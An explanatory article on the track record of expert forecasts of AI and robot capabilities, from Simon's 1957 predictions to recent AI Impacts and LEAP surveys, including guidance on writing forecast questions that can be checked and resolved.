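# Expert forecasts of AI and robot capabilities, and how they have turned out

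## What counts as a near-term prediction, and who makes them

Forecasting progress in artificial intelligence means predicting what AI systems or robots will be able to do, and by when. People have done this since the 1950s. Today researchers do it in surveys, company heads in interviews, and trained forecasters in tournaments that score their answers. Some of these forecasts are specific enough about the event and the year that anyone can later check whether they came true, but many are not.

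On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted that what everyone would accept as the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023, and that the key paper behind it was already out. Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, fit this description well, and the paper that introduced their basic design had appeared in June 2017. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) marks himself correct, but admits that he was lucky with the date and had no idea the big thing would be language models. A stricter judge might object that ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a month before the earliest date he gave.

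The robot example comes from a 1978 article, which reported that John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, said domestic robots were "anywhere from five to 500 years away". Muehlhauser (2016) found the remark while tracing old AI forecasts back to their sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. McCarthy's range runs from 1983 to 2478, so nobody alive today will live to see it proved wrong. He was probably being honest about how little he knew, but his forecast gave a reader in 1978 almost nothing to plan with.

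From here on, a near-term forecast means a prediction due within about five years of being made, so that its author can be held to it. Brooks's prediction just fits. It is also a "no earlier than" prediction, meaning that something will not happen before a given year. Such predictions come true if nothing happens, so they are easier to get right than predictions that something will happen by a given year.

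### Software, robots and the yardsticks

AI in software means AI that works through programs and online services and has no body, such as chat assistants and coding tools. The phrase "embedded software" has two meanings. It can refer to AI built into programs that people already use, such as a writing assistant inside a word processor, which counts as AI in software. Engineers usually use it to mean the code inside a device, such as the controller of a washing machine, which does not count. A driverless car does not count either, because although it relies on a lot of software, it has a body that it must move through traffic.

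Forecasts about AI in software often rely on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare systems. A forecast such as "An AI system will score 90% on this benchmark by December" is easy to check, but it is harder to judge how well the score measures ability. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, warn that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best systems score so near the top that the test no longer separates them. Test questions also leak into the material developers use to train their systems, so a high score may partly reflect memorisation.

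A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. In December 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, put the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours. Newer models have since exceeded that figure. It means that the model succeeded roughly half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about five hours, not that the model itself worked for five hours. An employer who needs a 95% success rate would have to look at much shorter tasks.

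### Demonstration, product, deployment

Take the forecast "Robots will fold laundry by the end of 2028". Suppose that in 2027 a laboratory releases a film of a robot folding a T-shirt. The researchers picked the shirt, laid it flat on a bare table, and kept the best of thirty takes. This is a demonstration, meaning that the robot did the task once under chosen conditions. If a demonstration counts, the forecast came true in 2027.

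Now suppose a company sells and delivers a robot that folds towels and T-shirts. This is a product because customers can buy it, even if it can't fold fitted sheets and only a few hundred people own one. Deployment means routine use at scale, with robots folding the washing every week in a great many homes or laundries because the owners find it worth the money. If there is only the film by the end of 2028, the same sentence could have been right for a forecaster who meant a demonstration and wrong for one who meant deployment.

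The robot in a film may also be teleoperated, meaning that a person in another room or country is steering its arms, often off camera. Such a film is decent evidence of what the arms can do, but it provides no evidence about the AI. Brooks ran into enough of these cases that he added a grade to his scorecard, "hemming and hawing", for events that seem to have happened as described while people the company never mentions keep the machine going.

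Sarma and colleagues draw similar distinctions for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They separate three points in time: when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that developed it), when it is used in widespread products or workflows, and when it has measurable effects on jobs, productivity or security. Computer scientists typically forecast the capability and economists the economic effects. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 can therefore both be right.

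The gaps vary widely in length. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories first adopted it, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch. Sarma and colleagues use both cases to caution against assuming that the old gaps will hold for AI. The ChatGPT case is a limited guide to robots, though, because someone has to build and deliver each one.

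### Who makes the forecasts

Academic researchers know which methods work and which failures are left out of demonstration videos, but their forecasts may be biased towards early dates. In *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies when advanced AI might arrive, gives two likely reasons for such a bias: optimists are more likely to become experts in the field, and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. Overall, the group guesses that AI predictions are less reliable than many other kinds of prediction but may still be fairly informative.

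The heads of AI laboratories and robot companies know the most about what is coming, because a new capability usually exists inside the company before anyone outside sees it. They also control the budget and the release date, so their forecasts are partly statements of intent. But a forecast can also attract investors, help with recruitment, or put pressure on a rival. Some leaders of frontier laboratories place AGI one to four years away, according to Sarma and colleagues. An outsider can't easily tell how much of such a date comes from unreleased results and how much from the need to raise money, so the leaders' earlier dated claims are a better guide than their tone.

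Superforecasters are people picked for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, and most are not AI specialists. They are practised at reading a question closely and asking how often similar things have happened before. Their reputation depends on their scores, which gives them a clear incentive to be accurate, but they cannot see laboratories' unreleased work. Sarma and colleagues note from earlier research that the pooled forecasts of skilled generalists can match or beat those of experts on well-specified questions, but they are more doubtful that this holds for unprecedented events. In one tournament on existential risk, superforecasters and specialists still disagreed substantially about AI after months of structured discussion.

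Bank analysts mostly forecast how many humanoid robots (robots shaped roughly like people) companies will ship, at what price, and who will profit. They read company accounts and follow the cost of parts, which gives them useful knowledge that many AI researchers lack. But they write for investors, and their employer may hope to earn fees from the companies they cover. Their most striking forecasts also tend to be about markets decades away, and few clients will remember by then who made them.

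Some forecasters keep a public log of their predictions. Brooks has promised to review his 2018 predictions every January until 2050. He labels each one "no earlier than" a year, "by" a year, or "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050. He leaves the original wording alone, writes what happened in a separate column, and colours the prediction as accurate, too optimistic or too pessimistic. He says the predictions have held up pretty well and were, if anything, a little too optimistic. Brooks grades himself, but because the text is fixed and public, readers can check his grades and disagree, as with the ChatGPT date above. An interview provides no such record. He says he also nearly predicted, at the end of 2017, when Bitcoin would fall to $200, but decided against it because he had no expertise in its price.

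### The early record

Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, made the most famous AI predictions in a banquet speech to the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. The speech presented a paper he had written with his colleague Allen Newell, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). He predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it; a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem; a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value; and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them.

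Only the chess prediction has a clear outcome. Its deadline was 1967, and IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years late. The others are worded more loosely, so people can disagree over, for example, whether a theorem is "important".

The extracts from Simon in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) include his evidence: a program that found proofs of theorems, another that played "a pretty fair game of checkers", several that played rudimentary chess, and a computer at the University of Illinois that composed music. He warned his audience that successful examples were still very few. In the vocabulary above, he extrapolated from a handful of demonstrations to world-class performance within a decade.

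The mathematician Richard Bellman soon objected. His *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* offered forecasters a "Principle of Optimism", which was never to make negative predictions. In *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, Simon and Newell (1958) took him to be calling their predictions incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist, and answered each charge. Simon never recanted, and in the e-mails of Rapaport and Simon (1998), written a year after Deep Blue's win, he called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. That verdict is defensible only if one grades the direction of the predictions and ignores their dates, which are most of the content of a near-term forecast.

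Simon later wrote, in 1960, that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually quote this line without its context. Muehlhauser found that in the original passage Simon expected people to keep their greatest advantage in, among other things, manual work that requires flexibility in rough surroundings. Simon's date for general capability was far too early, but he had a fair idea of which jobs people would keep.

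Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, supposedly went further. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article in *Life* magazine, quoted him as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. No such machine existed by 1978. But Minsky probably deserves less blame than he gets, because he vehemently denied the quotation as soon as he saw it and later called it made up. Muehlhauser gives other reasons to doubt the article. A researcher on the robot project who had spent a lot of time with Darrach complained that it contained imaginary quotations and described scenes Darrach never saw, and it calls Alan Turing "Ronald". This evidence doesn't prove what Minsky believed in 1970, and Muehlhauser adds that Minsky's recollection of more cautious views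 has no written support before 1981.

A fair test of Minsky's forecasting should use a prediction he published himself. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Not everyone in the field shared his confidence. In a 1972 poll of sixty-seven British and American computer scientists, which Muehlhauser also reports, 42% of those who answered put adult-human-level machine intelligence more than fifty years away.

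Anecdotes like these overrepresent colourful failures. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tried to look at the whole record, using a database of 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint where the forecaster had given a range. The dates varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. Predictions clustered 16 to 25 years ahead, a range that included 21 of the 62 "expert" predictions and 13 of the 33 "non-expert" ones. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that allowed the comparison fell within five years of the forecaster's expected end of life, which counts against the popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death.

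The paper's best-known conclusion, that experts are indistinguishable from non-experts, rests on a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that the column apparently used to identify experts actually recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction, with "expert authority" as one of the possible answers. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and Rodney Brooks himself therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error. Armstrong then recounted by the kind of person making the prediction:

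| Who made the prediction | Human-level AI 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong called the data incredibly sparse, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, the groups do look different, and the people who had staked their careers on building general AI were the most optimistic. After the correction, every group except "others" still tends to place human-level AI a couple of decades away. The claim that forecasters do this was already folk wisdom when Armstrong and Sotala set out to test it, and others have repeated it since. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) remark that predictions cluster around "in 25 years or so" no matter when one asks, and they cite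 later work by Armstrong and Sotala to support the view that such forecasts are unreliable. Sarma and colleagues repeat the observation but note that it comes from a limited dataset.

How much of this applies to near-term forecasts is uncertain. Nearly all the predictions in the database concerned human-level AI, and a forecaster who names a date twenty years away must wait most of a career to learn from the outcome. Armstrong and Sotala put great weight on this delay. In the research they draw on, experts judge best when they find out promptly whether they were right, and much worse when feedback comes late or never. A forecast due in two or three years can supply that feedback if it is worded clearly enough for people who disagree to settle whether the event happened.

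## Writing a prediction that can be checked

In January 2018 Rodney Brooks predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027. The prediction has an event, a threshold and a year. Brooks marked it correct in the summer of 2026, a few months early, because the share in 2025 was below 8.5% (*House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, 2026). The wording leaves open whether plug-in hybrids count, whether one quarter above 30% is enough, and which sales figures to use. These ambiguities didn't matter because the share was so far below 30%, but people would have argued about them if it had been 29%.

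A prediction's resolution is the ruling on whether the predicted event happened, and its resolution criteria are the rules for making that ruling. A forecaster has to write the criteria in advance, because people who already know the outcome tend to read unclear wording in whichever way suits them.

### What the criteria have to settle

A prediction needs to describe the event clearly enough that a stranger could judge whether it happened, and to give a number for any threshold. It also needs an exact deadline, because "by 2028" can mean before 2028 begins or before it ends, and in AI an extra year can change whether the prediction comes true.

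The date of the forecast matters as well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey run from 20 April to 11 May 2026. One question was how long the best 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert answered 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so a panelist who answered on 9 May had a much easier question than one who answered in April.

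The criteria should also specify which source decides the outcome and which version of it counts. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, checked a set of forecasts about benchmark scores. The median forecast for OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, was 60%. Epoch AI first gave the outcome as 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecast's error from 6.3 to 12.6 points. If a yes-or-no question had set its threshold at 70%, the answer would have changed from no to yes after publication. One way to prevent this is to agree that the figure on a given page on a given day is final.

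The source used to settle a question can also disappear, for instance when the owner of a benchmark stops testing new models. The criteria therefore need a backup source or a rule for cancelling the question. Answering "no" by default would reward everyone who predicted that nothing would happen, even if they were wrong.

Finally, someone has to settle disputes about whether a prediction came true. Brooks grades his own predictions, but a forecaster with money at stake should name judges with no financial interest in the result before the deadline.

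### A worked example

Brooks complains about "humanoid theater", in which companies show their robots in "homes" that are really film sets, with wide clear walkways and nobody else around. On the loosest reading, one such film would make the prediction "Humanoid robots will do household chores by 2028" true. Seven choices make the prediction specific enough to be worth forecasting.

A forecasting question about household robots should list several chores and require the same robot to do all of them. Otherwise, a robot that only carries laundry baskets would count as doing household chores.

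The homes should be new to the robot, because a robot that has practised for months in one kitchen may fail in another. Epoch AI calls transfer to new objects, places and tasks the main bottleneck, and notes that most demonstrations show robots whose developers tuned them for specific tasks in specific settings.

The prediction should state how many attempts the success rate will be measured over. If the pass mark is 90 out of 100, a robot whose true success rate is exactly 90% will pass only about 58% of the time, assuming the attempts are independent. The time limit should be generous, because robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people, and Epoch AI points out that a robot working while its owner is out could be five times slower without losing its value. The rule against teleoperation has to cover a remote worker who steps in only when the robot gets stuck, as well as one who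 steers it throughout.

Price and number sold separate a product from a deployment. In Manifold's *Which Company will be the first to sell 100.000 humanoid robots*, a question on a prediction market that runs on play money, any advertised price will do and the maker may charge a subscription. A forecaster who cares about ordinary households would want a price ceiling. The finished question might read:

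> Before 1 January 2029, will a single model of humanoid robot pass the test below and be bought or leased by at least 10,000 private households, at an advertised price of $20,000 or less in 2026 dollars, including the first year of any subscription? In 20 occupied homes that are new to both the robot and its maker, the robot attempts five chores once each: loading and emptying the dishwasher, washing and folding laundry, putting away groceries, wiping the kitchen surfaces, and tidying the living-room floor. It passes if it completes at least 90 of the 100 attempts, each in no more than five times the time an adult needs, with nobody steering or correcting it, on site or remotely. The test result must come from a published report by a tester with no financial tie to the maker, and the number of households from the maker's audited accounts. If either is missing on 31 March 2029, three judges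 named today rule by majority on the public evidence. If they find the evidence too weak to decide, the question is void.

Adding a condition to a prediction either lowers its probability or leaves it unchanged. The numbers in the second column below are made up to show the arithmetic.

| Condition | Chance, if everything above it holds | Running probability |
|---|---|---|
| A humanoid completes one chore on film | 99% | 99% |
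| One model does all five chores | 80% | 79% |
| Nobody steers or corrects it | 70% | 55% |
| The homes are new to it | 40% | 22% |
| It succeeds in 90 of 100 attempts | 35% | 8% |
| It takes at most five times as long as a person | 90% | 7% |
| It costs $20,000 or less | 60% | 4% |
| 10,000 households have one | 50% | 2% |

With these numbers, two people could agree about everything and still give the original sentence 99% and 2%, because they read it differently. The last factor, the chance of ten thousand sales, must assume that a cheap robot can already do the dishes reliably in strangers' homes. Such a robot would have plenty of buyers, so a forecaster who bases this factor on how unlikely the sales look today will make a forecast that is far too low.

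Real forecasts also depend on how demanding the criteria are. In October 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 42% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video would cost under $20,000 before 2030 (Metaculus question list, 2024). A robot could meet those criteria and still do household chores badly. The site's median date for a "reliable and general household robot" was August 2032. For a robot on sale to the public that can safely change a baby's nappy unassisted, the median was July 2041, though only 18 people had answered (Metaculus, *When will there be a robot available for sale*, 2024).

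The household question may still be hard to settle. If nobody tests a robot in twenty strangers' homes, the judges will have to guess the result from films and customer reviews, and the forecaster will partly be predicting their guess. A looser test would be more likely to take place but would give weaker evidence of what the robot can do.

### How wording fails

Brooks predicted in 2018 that no US resident, however rich, would be able to buy a flying car before 2036. He meant a vehicle that drives on roads and also flies. Since then, "flying car" has come to mean an electric multi-rotor aircraft that takes off vertically, has no wheels and can't move on the ground. The chief executive of one company told Brooks in March 2026 that it had sold six of its single-seat aircraft for four million dollars each. The prediction may already be wrong by ten years under the new meaning, but it still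 holds under the one Brooks intended.

Brooks keeps to what people meant by the term in 2018, which is fair. But his prediction doesn't include that definition, and a few words about driving on public roads would have settled the matter. When a prediction is unclear in this way, people agree on all the facts (six aircraft, four million dollars, no wheels) and still disagree about whether it came true. A forecaster can check for this in advance by describing a few borderline outcomes to two people with opposing views and asking each whether the prediction would count as correct.

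Other terms, such as AGI, are vague from the start. Sarma and colleagues require human-level performance at most valuable work. The Forecasting Research Institute uses a different definition in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of specialists, superforecasters and members of the public. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system that did most office work about as well as an average employee would fall well short of LEAP's definition. Two forecasters looking at the same machine could therefore disagree about whether "AGI by 2030" had come true.

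A company may also reach a threshold by a route the forecaster didn't foresee. Brooks predicted that no deployed robot before 2028 would handle the last ten yards of a delivery. Food-delivery robots are already on the streets, but somebody loads the food, the customer comes out to collect it, and a remote operator takes over when there is trouble. These robots don't count because Brooks specified that the robot must get from the vehicle into the house and put the package inside the front door. They probably would have counted if he had written only "robots will deliver to people's homes". For driverless taxis, however, he relaxed his criterion to include services in which remote staff can intervene.

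### Five formats

The household question requires a single probability for a fixed date. Manifold's *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* is a similar question with a deadline at the end of 2029. Traders put the probability at 67% in January 2025 and 49% by December. Such a forecast is easy to update and score, but it doesn't show whether a robot that missed the deadline would be likely to arrive in 2031 or in 2050.

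A median year with a range fills that gap. The Metaculus median of August 2032 for a household robot came with a range from April 2029 to June 2038, so a reader can see how unsure the forecasters were. The reader does have to check whether the median is conditional. In the institute's 2026 survey the median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. "Experts expect AGI by 2050" would be a natural headline and a wrong one, because 0.8 × 0.5 gives only about 40% by then. (The figure is rough, since it multiplies the medians of two separate answers.)

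Brooks's labels from January 2018 ("no earlier than", "by" and "not in my lifetime") are quicker to write. He sometimes combines two, as when he predicted that a major city would ban human drivers from a sizeable area no earlier than 2027 and by 2031. That prediction is wrong if the ban comes before 2027 or has not come by the 2031 deadline, which he now thinks will be missed. A "no earlier than" prediction on its own is wrong only if the event happens before the date. Brooks predicted that a robot able to find its way around almost any US home would be demonstrated in a laboratory no earlier than 2026, sold as an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and sold as an affordable one no earlier than 2035. He now says the last two dates are "in real danger" because he has seen no such demonstration. But the lack of a demonstration makes those two predictions more likely to be right, so he presumably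 means that he would now choose later years. The labels also give no probabilities, so nobody can check whether the things he was 90% sure of happened 90% of the time.

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. Each has a named event, a threshold and a deadline, and the following year's report grades it a hit, a partial or a miss (33 of 69 so far were full hits). The short deadline gives quick feedback, but a prediction that comes true late counts as a miss. In 2018 the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. The 2019 report graded this a miss, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. A "partial" covers the right event at the wrong size, the right trend through the wrong company, or a threshold that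 was nearly met. This grade is informative, but it makes lenient self-grading easier, as the report warns.

A scenario describes a whole future in a page or so, which helps people picture it. But every detail is another thing that has to come true, so a long scenario will almost never happen exactly as written. Forecasters therefore have to predict which of several scenarios will be closest to what happens, and someone has to judge which one was.

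### The LEAP dispute

The Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP, its panel of AI experts, in June 2025 and published the first results that November in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). One question offered three scenarios for the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI. The report said that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario. But panelists were asked to predict what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match.

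The LEAP survey asked for a share of votes. A footnote described the answers as the probability that panelists would choose a scenario, but the main text treated them as the probability of the scenario itself. Yarrow Bouchard, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the mismatch. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, another user, titotal, then worked out why it matters.

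Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. She expects the panel to choose "rapid" with 90% probability if progress really is rapid, and with 20% probability if it isn't. Her probability that "rapid" wins the vote is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. If an expert with the same view of the panel instead gave "rapid" a 23% chance of winning the vote, she would think rapid progress only about 4% likely. If she thought the panel had a 10% chance of being wrong, whether or not progress was rapid, the same 23% answer would mean she thought rapid progress about 16% likely.

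When a question asks for a vote share, the best answer depends on the scoring rule as well as the forecaster's beliefs. titotal imagines a panel of 57, of whom 49 would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid and 13 if it weren't. The average, weighted by the chance of each case, is about 21 people, or 37% of the panel. (titotal's post gives 20 people and 35%, which fits 11 votes in the second case better than 13.) That average is the best answer under squared error, the scoring rule used here, but under absolute error the best answer would be 13 people. Few panelists can have worked this out in the middle of a long survey.

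Many respondents may not have noticed what they were predicting. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly scenario descriptions, with no reminder at the end of what to predict. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, admitted that he had misread it. The researchers had already dropped another question, about students' use of AI, because so many respondents misunderstood it.

The institute corrected all three references to the result. The report now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The institute had also accepted Bouchard's earlier complaint that the report sometimes left out the words "best matching". Without those words, a reader might think the 23% referred to the rapid scenario coming true. But a world could fall well short of that scenario and still resemble it more than the other two.

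Its researchers also defended the design. They want to score the panel's accuracy, and anyone can count votes in 2030 even if people still disagree about how fast AI has progressed. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that a panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still give a useful forecast of his colleagues' votes. He also argued that the error had no large effect on the report because several pieces of evidence supported each of its five main findings.

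titotal accepted that the rest of the report stands, since this was one question out of 18. But only a handful of the 18 dealt with AI progress in general, and this was the figure people were likely to quote. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* duly presented it as the chance that experts gave to rapid progress. On the main point the critics are right. The corrected sentence describes the question accurately, but no correction can recover what the panelists believed about rapid progress, or even which question each of them thought they were answering.

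The new wording doesn't address Bouchard's other objection. Even the slow scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes by the end of 2030. In a comment under titotal's post, Bouchard called this far too ambitious for the lowest option and pointed to the Metaculus date of 2032 for a general household robot. The comparison is a little unfair, because the scenario's robot may be slow and may need a consistent environment and occasional human guidance. Still, panelists who read that this counts as slow progress may well raise their idea of normal progress. To test this, the institute would have to give part of the panel a less ambitious slow scenario and compare the answers.

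titotal's remedy is to ask experts directly how likely each scenario is, and then to ask separately how the panel will vote. The first answer shows what they believe, and the second can be scored. The institute's 2026 question about AGI goes part of the way, since it requests the probability that more than half the panel will agree, which nobody should mistake for a vote share. An expert who expects colleagues to declare AGI too early will still give an earlier date than the one she believes.

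## Collecting forecasts from experts

Even a well-worded question can produce very different forecasts, depending on who receives it, how the form is laid out and how the organisers combine the replies into one number. Organisers usually collect forecasts through one-off surveys, repeated panels, tournaments with rewards or open forecasting platforms.

### Surveys, panels, tournaments and platforms

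For a one-off survey, researchers draw up a list of experts, email them a questionnaire and publish the results. In 2012 and 2013, for example, Müller and Bostrom sent about 550 people a one-page questionnaire and up to two reminders. Such a survey requires little beyond the organisers' time. But most people on the list usually ignore the email, and those who reply may have the strongest views. Respondents also have little reason to think hard, because nobody rewards them for being right.

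A repeated panel surveys the same people each time, so changes in the average forecast mostly come from people changing their minds rather than from different people replying. The Forecasting Research Institute runs one such panel, LEAP. At the time of its first results, it had about 340 experts, who were computer scientists, AI company staff, economists and people who work on AI policy. They receive a new set of questions about once a month and give written reasons for their numerical forecasts. The institute also surveys about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

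The written reasons can reveal that a panelist has misread a question, which a number alone rarely does. The other two groups help show how much difference specialist knowledge makes. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article on surveys of AI researchers, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of LEAP's forecasts. But keeping several hundred busy people answering every month takes a lot of money and persuasion. Those who stay probably enjoy forecasting more than their colleagues do, and they also get practice at it, so the panel may slowly become less typical of its members' professions.

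A tournament scores the answers and rewards the most accurate forecasters, often with money. This gives people a reason to look things up, but the organisers have to find the prize money and can't award it for accuracy until the questions resolve. Giving a prize only to the winner also encourages gambling. Suppose such a contest has ten unrelated questions, and the right probability for each is 70%. A contestant who says 100% every time has about a 3% chance of a perfect score, which someone who honestly says 70% can never get. If enough contestants gamble in different ways, one of them will probably win. Organisers can discourage this by spreading the prize money over many finishing places.

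Anyone with an account can forecast on an open platform such as Metaculus. Each question has a page with its resolution criteria and a comment thread. Users enter a probability, or a range of dates if the question asks when something will happen, and can change it whenever there is news. The site combines their answers into a community forecast, which is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. It scores users once the question resolves. Most users forecast for free, so the main cost is paying staff to write questions and rule on the outcomes.

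A platform can respond to events much faster than a survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) notes that Metaculus's median date for the first general AI system moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. But users choose which questions to answer, and people who forecast AI in their spare time may well expect more from it than most people do. Some questions also attract very few forecasters, like the 18 who gave a date for the nappy-changing robot. Users can usually see the community forecast before they enter their own, so there may be far fewer independent opinions than forecasts.

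### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has run four large surveys of AI researchers, all led by Katja Grace. It invites a new list of authors each time but keeps nearly all the questions the same. In 2016 and 2022 it invited people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. In 2023 it added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). The most recent survey went out in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results 21 months later, in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

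The main question is about high-level machine intelligence, which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents are asked to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". A separate question is about the full automation of labour, which is defined almost identically but for occupations instead of tasks. The last two columns below show when the pooled forecast reaches a 50% chance. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio.

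| Survey | Authors invited | Responses | Response rate | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| June–August 2022 | A random half of NeurIPS and ICML | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | Six venues | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | Same six venues | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

In 2016 the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence was 45 years, and by the end of 2024 it was 18. Nearly half of that drop came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The change in who was invited to take the survey probably doesn't explain this part of the drop, because Grace and colleagues found that the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held very similar opinions to the full sample. Other researchers ran a follow-up in 2019, but it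 can't fill the gap in the table because, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), they reworded many of the questions.

Forecasts for specific tasks moved much less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys had 32 tasks in common, such as folding laundry and writing simple Python code. On average, the expected date moved one year earlier, though for 11 of the 32 it moved later. Of the 18 tasks in both the 2016 and 2023 surveys, 15 had later dates in 2023. Researchers had therefore changed their minds about the next few years much less than the thirteen-year jump in the headline forecast suggests.

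Each respondent gave three points, for instance a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average reached 50% as the headline year. The headline years are therefore not medians of people's answers, although even Grace and colleagues sometimes call them that. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls.

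AI Impacts had to decide how to treat people who answered "never", and in 2023 it replaced that answer with 100 million years. This does little harm when one averages probabilities, because the person's probability curve stays near zero for the whole period of interest. If AI Impacts had instead averaged the dates given by its 1,714 respondents, a single "never" would have made the average date for high-level machine intelligence more than 50,000 years later.

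### Near-identical questions, distant answers

AI Impacts also tested whether the form of a question affects the answer. In the 2023 survey, it asked a random half of the respondents how likely high-level machine intelligence was within 10, 20 and 40 years (fixed years). It asked the other half in how many years the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90% (fixed probabilities). A person with a settled view should give consistent answers to both questions, but the fixed-years answers put a 50% chance 34 years away, while the fixed-probabilities answers put it 17 years away.

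Respondents got one of the two forms at random, so the difference almost certainly comes from the form. One possible reason is that asking when the chance will reach 90% implies that it eventually will, whereas someone given fixed years can write 20% for all three. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups. If AI Impacts had used only one form, it would have announced roughly 2040 or 2057, depending on which it used.

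The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is even larger. It was 69 years in 2023, more than 60 in both earlier surveys, and still 56 in 2024. The two dates should be close together, because if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it's hard to think of an occupation they couldn't do. The near-term forecasts differ too. The 2023 respondents gave a 10% chance that machines could do all tasks by 2027, but didn't give the same chance for all occupations until 2037.

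Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes this, but they point out two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before answering the question about occupations, people had to forecast when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and then name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job may have made them more likely to choose a distant date.

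A third estimate in the same survey is closer to the earlier date. Respondents said how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. If someone started ten years ago and thinks the area has come a third of the way, the rest will take another twenty years at the same speed. The median of these projections was 19 years, compared with 24 years for all tasks and 93 for all occupations. This is weak evidence that the all-occupations date of 2116 is the outlier, because the projections assume a constant speed and each respondent judged only one area.

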